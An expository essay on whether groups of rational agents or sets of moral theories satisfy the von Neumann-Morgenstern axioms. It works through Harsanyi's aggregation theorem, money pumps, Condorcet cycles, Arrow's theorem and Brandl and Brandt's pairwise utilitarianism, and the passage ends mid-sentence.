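# Does a group of rational agents, or a set of rational moral theories, have von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences?

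## What it takes for a person or a group to be VNM-rational

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a short list of conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. Anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if she had given every possible outcome a number, multiplied each number by the outcome's probability, added up the results for each gamble, and taken the gamble with the largest total. The numbers are her utilities, and the total is the gamble's expected utility. A person who meets the conditions is called VNM-rational, after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

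Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is about a single chooser. But families, firms and parliaments also choose under uncertainty, and so does a person who wavers between several moral theories, each with its own ranking of her options. In each case, one decision has to be made from many rankings. If every member of the group, whether a person or a theory, is VNM-rational, is the group VNM-rational too?

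### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. L ≻ M means that L is preferred to M, L ∼ M means indifference between them, and L ≽ M means that L is at least as good as M. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the four conditions, or axioms, in a common modern form. This section uses their example of a person who likes bananas most, then strawberries, then coconuts.

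1. Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Between a strawberry and a coin flip for a banana or a coconut, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. She likes bananas more than strawberries and strawberries more than coconuts, so she had better like bananas more than coconuts.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. Some gamble on a banana, with a coconut as the penalty, beats a sure strawberry, and some worse gamble loses to it.
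4. Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every N and every p above 0 and below 1. She prefers a banana to a strawberry, so she prefers a coin flip for a banana or a coconut to a coin flip for a strawberry or a coconut.

A technical assumption goes with these: she treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as one lottery with the same overall probabilities.

The representation theorem runs in both directions. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ for outcome xᵢ,

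L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ).

We can construct her utilities by assigning 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one probability p at which she is indifferent between a sure strawberry and a lottery that gives a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. That probability is the strawberry's utility. Suppose it is 0.6, and that an apple's utility, found the same way, is 0.2. Independence lets her replace each fruit in a coin flip between a strawberry and an apple with the lottery she finds equally good. She then has a 0.6 chance of a banana half the time and a 0.2 chance the other half, which is a 0.4 chance overall. The coin flip's utility is therefore 0.4, the average of the two fruits' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the expected-value form comes from repeating this substitution and then applying the ordinary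 laws of probability.

The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent her preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5, since each new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, the utility functions u and au + b represent the same preferences for any positive a and any b, so her preferences fix her utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point.

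Two travellers can have the same preferences over every lottery even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. Their preferences don't show whether a unit of one traveller's utility equals a unit of the other's, so a rule that adds utilities across a group's members needs some other basis for comparing them.

One more fact about VNM agents follows in two lines. Let x* be the best outcome that a lottery L can yield. Then

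Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢu(x*) = u(x*),

so the agent likes x* at least as much as L. A VNM agent never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes. If a group would rather toss a coin between two outcomes than have either of them for certain, no utility function over those outcomes describes it.

### Reading preferences off choices

The axioms apply to a ranking, but a vote or a bargain produces only a choice from a menu, the set of options available in one decision. A different menu needs a new vote or a new round of bargaining. So we need a rule for deriving a group's preferences from its choices before we can say whether those preferences are transitive.

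The simplest rule infers preferences from choices between pairs of options. *Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, defines a person as preferring A to B if she is disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. Applying this definition to a committee means having it choose between every pair of options. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if preference is nothing more than choice, and the agent has to choose something, completeness holds automatically. A deadlocked committee that falls back on the status quo would count as preferring it, even though its members would not describe the outcome that way.

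A second rule uses choices from menus of any size. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, treat the agreements that bargainers reach as economists treat a consumer's purchases. The group reveals a preference for x over y if it picks x from some menu that also contains y. Bargaining needs a rule like this because bargainers rarely face menus of exactly two options. If they could agree on x or on y, they could also agree to toss a coin between them.

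This reading can leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose option x gives two bargainers utilities of 1 and 2, option y gives them 2 and 1, and the group always picks the option with the largest product of utilities, the rule John Nash proposed in 1950. Every menu that includes both x and y also includes a coin flip between them, which gives each bargainer an expected utility of 1.5. The product for the coin flip is 2.25, compared with 2 for x or y. The group therefore never picks x or y when both are available, and Peters and Wakker point out that no chain of its other choices ranks the two either.

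Choices reveal stable preferences only if they are consistent across menus. The basic requirement is contraction consistency, which means that if a group chooses x from a large menu, it also chooses x from any smaller menu that still contains x. A committee that picks Lisbon from Lisbon, Oslo and Rome should still pick Lisbon when Rome drops out. If it switches to Oslo, it shows menu dependence, because its choice between Lisbon and Oslo depends on whether Rome is available.

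Some apparent violations look sensible. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will take the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but the medium one when a large slice is added. The usual reply is that the options are described in too little detail, since taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is a different act from taking it when a larger one is there. John Broome defends transitivity in the same way, arguing that if the context changes how the agent sees an option, the option's description should include the context. The reply works, but too easily, because with enough detail in the descriptions no two menus have an option in common, and then no choice can violate the condition.

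If a group's choice rule picks exactly one option from every finite menu and satisfies contraction consistency, its choices give a complete and transitive ranking. The ranking is transitive because the choices cannot form a cycle. Suppose the group picks x over y, y over z and z over x. It must also pick something from the menu of all three. If it picks x, contraction consistency requires it to pick x from the pair x and z, but it picks z from that pair. Picking y or z leads to the same kind of contradiction.

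The condition guarantees less in bargaining, where coin flips between options are always available. Peters and Wakker prove that a bargaining rule that picks a single option satisfies it exactly when some pairwise relation explains all the choices, but that relation can contain cycles. Even if the bargainers never pass up an option that is better for one of them and no worse for the others, cycles of four options are possible with two bargainers, and cycles of three with three. If small changes in the menu also produce only small changes in the choice, cycles are impossible with two bargainers but still possible with three or more.

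A related condition concerns the order of business. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied rules whose result does not depend on how one divides up the menu. Split the menu into parts S and T, choose from each part, and then choose among the winners. Path independence requires the same result as a choice from the whole menu at once:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)),

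where C(S) is whatever the group chooses from S. A group with the cycle above fails. Let x meet y first: x wins, then loses to z. Let y meet z first: y wins, then loses to x. Whoever draws up the agenda picks the winner.

For rules that pick a single winner, path independence implies contraction consistency. If x wins on the whole menu and belongs to part S, it must have won in S to reach the final round.

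Three different conditions have "independence" in their names. The VNM independence axiom is about mixing lotteries. In bargaining theory, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" usually means contraction consistency, which Nash introduced there in 1950 and which concerns removing options from the menu while the members' preferences stay fixed. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded the modern theory of voting, used the same phrase for the condition that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x and y. This condition applies even when the options stay fixed and a member changes her mind about z. Blin (1976) attributes part of the confusion between the two to Arrow himself, who illustrated his condition with an example that has nothing to do with it.

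### Four ways to fall short

A group of VNM-rational members can fail to be VNM-rational in four ways:

- Cycles. The group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so transitivity fails. Majority voting can produce this from members who each have a perfectly orderly ranking.
- Gaps. The group neither prefers one option to the other nor finds them equally good, so completeness fails. A slight improvement to one of the options would break a tie, but it can leave a gap where it was.
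- Failure of independence. The group has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, but no utility function has expected values that match it.
- Menu dependence. The choice between two options changes with what else is available, so no single ranking lies behind the group's choices.

Continuity can fail as well, for instance when one member's preferences settle everything and a second member only breaks ties.

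The standard argument against violating these axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the trader worse off for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays a dealer 10 cents to swap it for C, another 10 to swap C for B, and another 10 to get A back. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

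According to the entry, the argument assumes that the collector can trade stamps for money and that there is always some sum she will pay for the next exchange, however much she has already lost. A group without shared money may not meet either assumption, but if its preferences are cyclic, whoever controls the agenda can still determine its decisions.

The money-pump argument is weaker against violations of independence. Many people violate the axiom. Most choose one million euros for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also choose a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million, with nothing otherwise. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function allows both. This is the Allais paradox, and people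 disagree about whether these choices are a mistake.

The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues that violating Independence is not a mistake, and describes the money pump in order to answer it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B when those are the only options, but prefers a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C. She starts with the flip between A and C, and pays a little to replace A with B. If the coin gives her B, C is no longer possible, so she pays again to get A back. If the coin gives her C, she has paid once and received what she would have got anyway.

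The essay's answer, taken from the philosopher Edward McClennen, is that she can refuse the second trade. She chose a plan after considering the whole gamble and can stick to it, even if B looks worse than A once the coin has landed. This seems right, because the money pump works only on agents who reconsider at every step. But a group also needs some way to hold the loser of the toss to the result, since he has a reason to reopen the question.

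If one member decides everything, the members' rationality trivially carries over to the group, because the group takes over his ranking and his utility function. Whether it carries over is an interesting question only when the other members' preferences count for something, at the very least when the group has to prefer whatever all its members prefer. The best-known result about such groups, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, does not answer this question. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, the theorem assumes that the overall ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, just as each individual's does, and derives a sum of utilities from that. Someone who doubts this assumption will want to know which ways of combining the members' preferences would make it true.

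## Adding up the members' utilities

Harsanyi's theorem is about a group whose members all evaluate the same lotteries, using the same probabilities. The members could be the citizens of a country, the states of the European Union, or the moral theories that one person is unsure about, to take three of the cases listed by Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*. The theorem has three premises:

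1. Every member is VNM-rational.
2. The group is VNM-rational.
3. Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Let u₁, …, uₘ be utility functions for the m members and u_G a utility function for the group. Then there are numbers c₀, c₁, …, cₘ such that, for every outcome x,

u_G(x) = c₀ + c₁u₁(x) + … + cₘuₘ(x).

The group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Nothing in the proof supports the second premise.

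### The proof

Hänni gives a short proof for a finite number of outcomes. With n outcomes, we can write a utility function as a vector of n utilities and a lottery as a vector of n probabilities. The lottery's expected utility is the dot product of these vectors, which is the sum of each probability times the matching utility. Let S be the set of all sums of multiples of the members' utility vectors and the constant vector (1, …, 1). We have to show that u_G lies in S.

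Split u_G into a part s that lies in S and a remainder w at right angles to everything in S. Take the lottery p that gives every outcome the same probability, and shift it slightly in the direction of w to get q = p + εw. The entries of w add up to zero, because w is at right angles to (1, …, 1), so the probabilities in q still add up to 1. A small enough ε keeps them all positive. Every member is indifferent between p and q, since their expected utilities differ by εw·uᵢ = 0. By Pareto indifference the group is indifferent too, so

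0 = εw·u_G = εw·(s + w) = ε‖w‖².

Therefore w = 0, and u_G lies in S. If the group cared about something that none of its members cared about, we could find two lotteries that differ only in that respect, and the group would prefer one of them even though every member was indifferent.

People who care about equality tend to reject a step that is hard to see in the algebra. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate it with two people, Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In the second, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other person gets a coconut. Ann has the same chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has the same chance of a strawberry, so the group has to be indifferent between the lotteries. It therefore can't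 care whether the two win and lose together or one wins when the other loses. This is why Ann's apple adds the same amount to the group's utility whatever Bob gets.

### The weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. As Hänni points out, a group that maximises minus the sum of its members' utilities satisfies the condition, even though it does the opposite of whatever they all want. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses results by the economist John Weymark that show what stronger conditions add:

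- If the group finds p at least as good as q whenever every member does, we can choose weights that are all non-negative.
- If the group also prefers p to q whenever some member does and no member disagrees, we can choose weights that are all positive.
- If each member has some pair of lotteries that she ranks and that leaves everyone else indifferent, the weights are unique up to a common scaling factor.

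The first of these needs a different proof. The weighted sums of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights and any constant added, form a closed cone. If u_G lay outside this cone, a flat surface through the origin would separate u_G from it. We could then shift probability at right angles to that surface, in a direction that the group dislikes but no member does.

The sign of a member's weight means little when that member's utility is a weighted sum of the others'. Suppose the third member's utility is always the sum of the first two members' utilities. Then u₁ + u₂ + u₃ equals 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃, so the third member's weight is 1 or −1 depending on how we write the same group utility. This example is adapted from *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015).

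The strict form of the Pareto principle, under which the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, gives the same result if there is at least one pair of options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which asks how an artificial agent should combine people's preferences, has a short proof. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. If we mix a small chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the group does too. As the chance shrinks to zero, continuity rules out a group preference for B over A. Swapping A and B rules out the opposite preference, so the group is also indifferent.

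If no such pair exists, the strict form doesn't constrain the group's preferences. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, recalls an example of Weymark's with three outcomes and two members. One member wants the first outcome to be as likely as possible, and the other wants it to be as unlikely as possible. They never share a strict preference, so the strict form allows the group to care only about getting the third outcome rather than the second, even though neither member cares which of those two occurs.

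Each member's weight also has to stay the same from one subject to the next. In an example from a comment on the post, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Someone who thinks each sex should have more say about its own diseases might double Alice's number for breast cancer and Bob's for prostate cancer. The prostate cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the group picks the prostate cure even though Alice and Bob both prefer the breast cure.

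The theorem otherwise leaves the choice of weights open, and equal weights are not always fair. Another comment gives the example of an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, and an altruist, who cares about the average of his pleasure and hers. Adding their utilities gives his pleasure a weight of 1.5 and hers a weight of 0.5, so his counts three times as much because she is generous. For a related reason, Hänni suspects that we should accept the Pareto principle only for people's preferences about their own welfare.

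Two recent papers extend the theorem. Nascimento shows that it holds approximately if the group respects unanimity approximately. A group respects unanimity to within ε if, whenever every member finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. This is true exactly when the group's utility function is everywhere within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights. For example, if the group's utilities run from 0 to 100 and it never overrides its members' unanimous judgment by more than 2 points, some weighted sum matches its utilities to within 1 point. The result relaxes the third premise but keeps the second, that the group has a VNM utility function.

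*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) relaxes completeness instead. Each member, like the group, has a set of utility functions and reserves judgment between two lotteries unless all the functions in the set agree. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that, under the usual Pareto principle, each of the group's utility functions is roughly a weighted sum of functions from the members' sets. The 2026 paper adds a complementary principle that requires the group to respect every combination of one function from each member. A group whose members have incomplete preferences can therefore satisfy a version of Harsanyi's theorem without being VNM-rational.

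### Utility and welfare

Harsanyi believed that his theorem gave a new foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about how to represent preferences. A person's VNM utilities summarise her choices among lotteries, and Harsanyi hadn't shown that they also measure how well off she is.

The difference can change what the group does. Suppose two people are so cautious that each one's VNM utility is the square root of his welfare. The group can give each of them a welfare of 4, or give one of them 9 and the other nothing. A classical utilitarian chooses the second option, because total welfare is then 9 instead of 8. A group that follows Harsanyi with equal weights chooses the first, because the VNM utilities then add up to 4 instead of 3.

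Weymark added that even the summing depends on a convention. If utilities are never negative, the square of a member's expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order as the expected utility itself. If we describe every member by these squares, nobody's preferences change, but the group now ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the square roots of its members' numbers rather than a weighted sum of the numbers themselves.

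Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by giving Sen the independent notion of welfare that he asked for. They imagine an observer who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, where each member's welfare is higher in the outcomes that he prefers. They then assume that the observer can extend her ranking to lotteries while obeying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, her VNM utility is a weighted sum of the members' VNM utilities. It also has to rise with total welfare. So there are increasing functions f and g₁, …, gₘ such that

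f(w₁ + … + wₘ) = g₁(w₁) + … + gₘ(wₘ),

where wᵢ is member i's welfare and gᵢ(wᵢ) is his VNM utility times his weight. If the members' welfare levels can vary independently, this equation has only one kind of solution: each function multiplies by a constant, the same one for everybody, and adds another. Each member's VNM utility is then simply his welfare on a different scale. Any other group that meets Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

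The two cautious people show what the assumption rules out. An observer who cares about total welfare is indifferent between giving each of them a welfare of 4 and giving either one 8 and the other 0. With weights b₁ and b₂, the weighted sums of their VNM utilities for these three outcomes are 2b₁ + 2b₂, 2.83b₁ and 2.83b₂, which can't all be equal if the weights are positive. If these people exist, nobody can simultaneously maximise total welfare, obey the VNM axioms and respect their unanimous indifference between lotteries.

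Fleurbaey and Mongin seem right to conclude that the theorem bears on utilitarianism. But they acknowledge that someone who thinks welfare and attitudes to risk are separate can treat the same argument as a reason to reject one of Harsanyi's premises for groups.

### Why should the group be VNM-rational?

According to the forum post, anyone who combines preferences other than by adding up utilities risks a choice that is bad for everybody. This follows if the group is VNM-rational, but not otherwise. Suppose a group has two members, x and y, and three possible outcomes. Outcome A is worth 0 to x and 4 to y, B is worth 1 to each, and C is worth 4 to x and 0 to y.

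Suppose the group follows the maximin rule, ranking each lottery by the expected utility of whichever member does worse. It prefers B to A, because the worse-off member gets 1 from B and 0 from A. A coin flip between B and C gives x an expected utility of 2.5 and y 0.5, while a coin flip between A and C gives each member 2. The group prefers the second flip, so mixing both options with C reverses its preference, which violates Independence. But the group never goes against a unanimous preference between two lotteries, because if both members expect more utility from one lottery, the lower of their two expected utilities is also higher for that lottery.

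A VNM-rational group could also prefer B to A and B to C. It must then prefer B to the coin flip between A and C, although both members prefer the flip. Anyone who thinks the group should choose B over A and B over C therefore has to give up either Independence or the Pareto principle. One commenter on the post notes that most ways of combining preferences give up the group's VNM-rationality, and doesn't think that is terrible.

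The best argument for keeping the group VNM-rational comes from another comment, which applies the Pareto principle to whole policies. A policy says in advance what the group will choose from each menu that it might face. Suppose there is an equal chance that the group will have to choose between A and B and that it will have to choose between B and C. It has four policies:

| From A and B | From B and C | x's expected utility | y's expected utility |
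|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 2 | 2 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 |

If the group uses maximin, it chooses B from either menu, and each member gets a utility of 1. If it adds up utilities, it chooses A from the first menu and C from the second, and each member gets an expected utility of 2. Before they learn which menu they will face, both members would prefer the group to add up utilities rather than use maximin.

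The result holds for any group that can also choose a policy at random. The expected utilities that such a group can give its members form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two points in the set is also in the set. Suppose that no available policy would be better for every member than the group's policy. Then the convex set of points that would be better for everyone doesn't overlap with the set of available points, so a flat surface separates them. The slope of that surface gives non-negative weights, not all zero, for which the group's policy has the largest weighted sum of expected utilities. A policy's weighted sum is an average over the menus that might come up, so the policy must also pick an option with the largest weighted sum from every menu that has a positive probability. The group therefore chooses as a VNM-rational agent could. In the example, any weight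 for x between a quarter and three quarters of the total selects A from the first menu and C from the second.

This argument derives the VNM-rationality that Harsanyi assumes, but only if the members choose a policy in advance. Once the group learns that it has to choose between A and B, x gets nothing under the agreed policy but would get 1 from B. Like the loser of a coin toss, he has a reason to renegotiate.

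The members also have to agree about which decisions are likely. Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo (2022) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that Harsanyi's theorem is the starting point for work on combining preferences under uncertainty, but that members who disagree about probabilities may not agree on which policy is better. Hänni notes that the ordinary Pareto condition, which compares two lotteries at a time, suits members who assign no probabilities to the decisions ahead of them.

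Even members who agree about the probabilities will choose weights that suit the decisions they expect. Suppose they expect two equally likely kinds of decision. In the first, the group can give either 3 units of utility to x or 1 to y, and in the second, either 3 to x or 2 to y. With equal weights, x gains both times. If the members want both x and y to get something, they can count y's utility double, so that x gains in the first kind of decision (3 against 2) and y gains in the second (4 against 3). But if only the second kind comes up, y gains every time. The policy was still Pareto optimal, as it is for any fixed positive weights, but x wouldn't have agreed to those weights if he had known which decisions would come up. If the members renegotiate whenever their expectations change, no single utility function describes the group's choices over time.

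A further problem arises when the edge of the convex set is flat. In an example from the comments, one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Success is worth 1 to each and failure is worth 0. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it to fighting, but giving the universe to either agent for certain leaves the other worse off than a fight would. If their utilities are weighted equally, the coin toss is optimal, but so is giving the universe to either agent for certain. If the weights are unequal, the only optimal choice is to give it to the agent with the larger weight. A group that insists on the toss therefore prefers a lottery to each of its outcomes, which no VNM-rational agent does.

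One reply in the comments is that the agents could toss the coin once to decide which VNM-rational agent to create to act for them. But that agent only carries out the result. The original two are the ones who prefer to toss the coin, and their joint preferences are still not VNM-rational.

The same difficulty comes up in ordinary partnerships. Suppose Alice and Bob share a bakery and each values cake in proportion to the amount. If they maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, they give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or are indifferent to who gets it. Even so, both may get more cake than they would from an even split. Say that a week's flour makes 10 of Alice's favourite cakes or 8 of Bob's in half of all weeks, and 8 of hers or 10 of his in the other half. With equal weights, all the flour goes to the person whose cakes need less of it that week, and each averages 5 cakes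 a week. If they split the flour evenly every week, each averages 4.5.

But Alice and Bob can get the extra half cake only if they trust each other. Each gains by overstating how much cake matters to them, and whoever gets nothing this week has a reason to walk out before next week. If they can't check each other's claims or enforce the agreement, they may do better with a procedure that leaves each some control, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose a piece. This can lose some of what they could have gained by pooling everything, and the resulting choices may not fit a single utility function.

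## Majority voting between pairs of options

A majority vote between two options requires knowing only which one each member prefers, whereas adding up members' utilities requires knowing how strongly each member feels and how one member's feelings compare with another's. Every member has the same say, and an option that everyone prefers always wins. But as Condorcet noticed in 1785, a group that votes this way can have cyclic preferences.

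### Condorcet's cycle

Suppose three VNM-rational members have the following utilities for three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second member | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Third member | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The first and third members prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one.

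If the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, there are three possible agendas:

| First vote | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

If members vote for whichever option they prefer in each pair, the option that enters last wins, so a chair who wants C starts with A against B. The members can defeat this plan by looking ahead. They know that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat it, so the first vote is a choice between C and B. The first and second members prefer B, so B wins. The same reasoning makes C win under the second agenda and A under the third, so a chair who expects the members to look ahead can still get C by using the second agenda.

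The group can also be money-pumped. Suppose it has A, and a dealer offers to replace A with C for a small fee from each member who gains. The second and third members accept. The dealer then offers B for C, which the first and second members accept, and finally A for B, which the first and third accept. The group now has A again. Each member's gains of 0.6 and 0.4 cancel their loss of 1, so each is worse off by the two fees they paid. No member would have agreed to all three trades as a package, even though a majority wanted each one.

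### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends to other rules based on the members' rankings. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking whatever the members' rankings are. Suppose also that the group prefers x to y whenever every member does, and that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x and y. Then the rule has a dictator, a member whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

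One proof uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of members is decisive if, for any x and y, the group prefers x to y whenever all of them do. The whole group is decisive, because it respects unanimous preferences. Suppose we split any decisive set with more than one member into two parts, G and H, and everyone in G ranks the options A-B-C, everyone in H B-C-A, and everyone else C-A-B. All the members of G and H prefer B to C, so the group does too. If the group also prefers B to A, it sides with H against everyone else. If it doesn't, it finds A at least as good as B, so by transitivity it prefers A to C and sides with G against everyone else. By a standard lemma, a set that prevails against everyone else on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. So either G or H is decisive, and we can keep splitting the decisive part until it has only one member.

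Arrow's rule uses only rankings. VNM utilities contain more information, so using them might help. If the first member's utility for B rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in Condorcet's case, B's total rises to 1.9 while the totals for A and C stay at 1.6, but no member's ranking changes, so every majority vote comes out as before.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds for rules that use utilities but can't compare one member's with another's. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) explains why. When the group ranks A and B, Arrow's condition lets it use only the members' utilities for A and B. Since each member's scale is arbitrary, we can rewrite utilities of 1 and 0.6 as 1 and 0.9, or as 100 and 0, so the two numbers show only which option the member prefers. Her attitude to gambles involving a third option, C, would show how large the gap is, but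 the condition excludes that evidence.

One way to make utilities comparable is to rescale each member's to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. This gives a transitive ranking but violates Arrow's condition. In Brandl and Brandt's example, one member's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and the other's are 1/3, 1 and 0. A's total is 4/3 and B's is 1. If the first member's utility for B were 1/2, B would win with 3/2, even though both members would still rank A and B as before. Rescaling separately for each menu can bring back the cycle, because on a menu of two options every member's utilities become 1 and 0, and adding them is the same as taking a majority vote.

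### Single-peaked preferences

Arrow's theorem assumes that the members can have any rankings. The best-known way around it is to suppose that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. If three members' favourite tax rates are 10%, 20% and 40%, the second and third members will vote for 20% over any lower rate, and the first and second will vote for it over any higher one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median member's favourite always wins in this way. With an odd number of members, the majority's preferences are also transitive. Condorcet's three options can't form such a line, because each is some member's last choice, and the middle option on a line is never anyone's last choice.

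Even with single-peaked preferences, the group may not be VNM-rational. Suppose the first member's utilities for tax rates of 10%, 20% and 40% are 1, 0.4 and 0, and the third member's are 0, 0.4 and 1. The group prefers 20% to either of the other rates. But a coin flip between 10% and 40% gives the first and third members an expected utility of 0.5 each, which is more than the 0.4 they get from 20%, so they outvote the second member and the group chooses the flip. The group therefore prefers the flip to 20% even though it prefers 20% to both of the flip's possible outcomes, and no VNM utility function can represent those preferences.

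In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority voting between options that differ in two or more respects. He represented the options as points in a space and assumed that each member prefers points closer to her favourite. He proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, unless some point loses to no other point. Such points are rare, because the members' favourites have to balance on all sides of them.

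Something similar happens when three selfish members divide £99. Starting from £33 each, the first and second members vote for a split of £50, £49 and nothing. The first and third then vote for £51, nothing and £48, and the second and third vote for nothing, £1 and £98. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore get the third member almost all the money in three votes. If the group can also throw money away, the first two members will then vote for £1, £2 and nothing, which is worse for all three than the equal split they started with.

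### Choosing a lottery

A group with cyclic preferences can't choose a best option from A, B and C, and it can't choose a best lottery over them by majority vote either. An equal chance of each option gives every member in Condorcet's case an expected utility of about 0.53. If we move a little probability from B to A, the first and third members gain, and the new lottery wins by two votes to one. Every lottery can be beaten in this way, because it gives some probability to at least one option, and two members prefer another option to that one.

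Brandl and Brandt avoid this by dropping the requirement that preferences be transitive. They study convex sets of options, such as all the lotteries over A, B and C or all the ways to divide a sum of money. In place of transitivity, they assume that both the members' and the group's preferences are continuous, are preserved when options are mixed and satisfy a technical symmetry condition. The group must still respect unanimous preferences and meet Arrow's condition, and it must treat its members equally. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least five basic options and a sufficiently wide range of possible preferences, only one rule meets all these requirements, which they call pairwise utilitarianism.

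Let m(a, b) be the number of members who prefer a to b, minus the number who prefer b to a. The group prefers lottery p to lottery q if

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)q(b)m(a, b)

is positive, where the sum runs over all pairs of options. Another way to put this is to imagine drawing one option from p, another from q, and a member at random. The group prefers p if the member is more likely to prefer the option from p than the option from q.

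Between sure options, pairwise utilitarianism is majority voting, so Condorcet's cycle remains. But there is always at least one lottery that no other lottery beats. This follows from a game in which two players each name an option, and the player who names a wins m(a, b) points from the player who names b. The game treats the players alike, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each can choose an option using a lottery that doesn't lose on average, whatever the other player does. In Condorcet's case, the only such lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3.

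In Brandl and Brandt's main example, 100 delegates vote on four proposals for dividing a national budget. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and C by 80 each and beats B by 10. The group's choice is a mixture of 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. When three options form a cycle, each one's share is proportional to the margin in the vote between the other two, so C's share is four times A's or B's. Because the delegates are dividing money, they can adopt the mixture as a budget instead of drawing lots, with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military. The rule satisfies contraction consistency, so the group would choose the same budget if D were removed.

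Brandl and Brandt argue that the money pump depends on offering the group only a few options at a time. If the group can choose from all the mixtures, it picks one that no other beats, so it has no reason to trade. This seems right for a budget. But if Condorcet's members draw lots and get A, two of them will want to trade it for C.

Pairwise utilitarianism doesn't make the group VNM-rational. The delegates as a group find the chosen mixture exactly as good as A and exactly as good as B, but prefer A to B. More surprisingly, the theorem also rules out most VNM-rational members. A member who ranks the options A-B-C has to prefer a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to a sure B, however bad C is, because A is more likely to come up than C. With four options, even one person who compares lotteries this way can have cyclic preferences. If she ranks the options A-B-C-D, she prefers:

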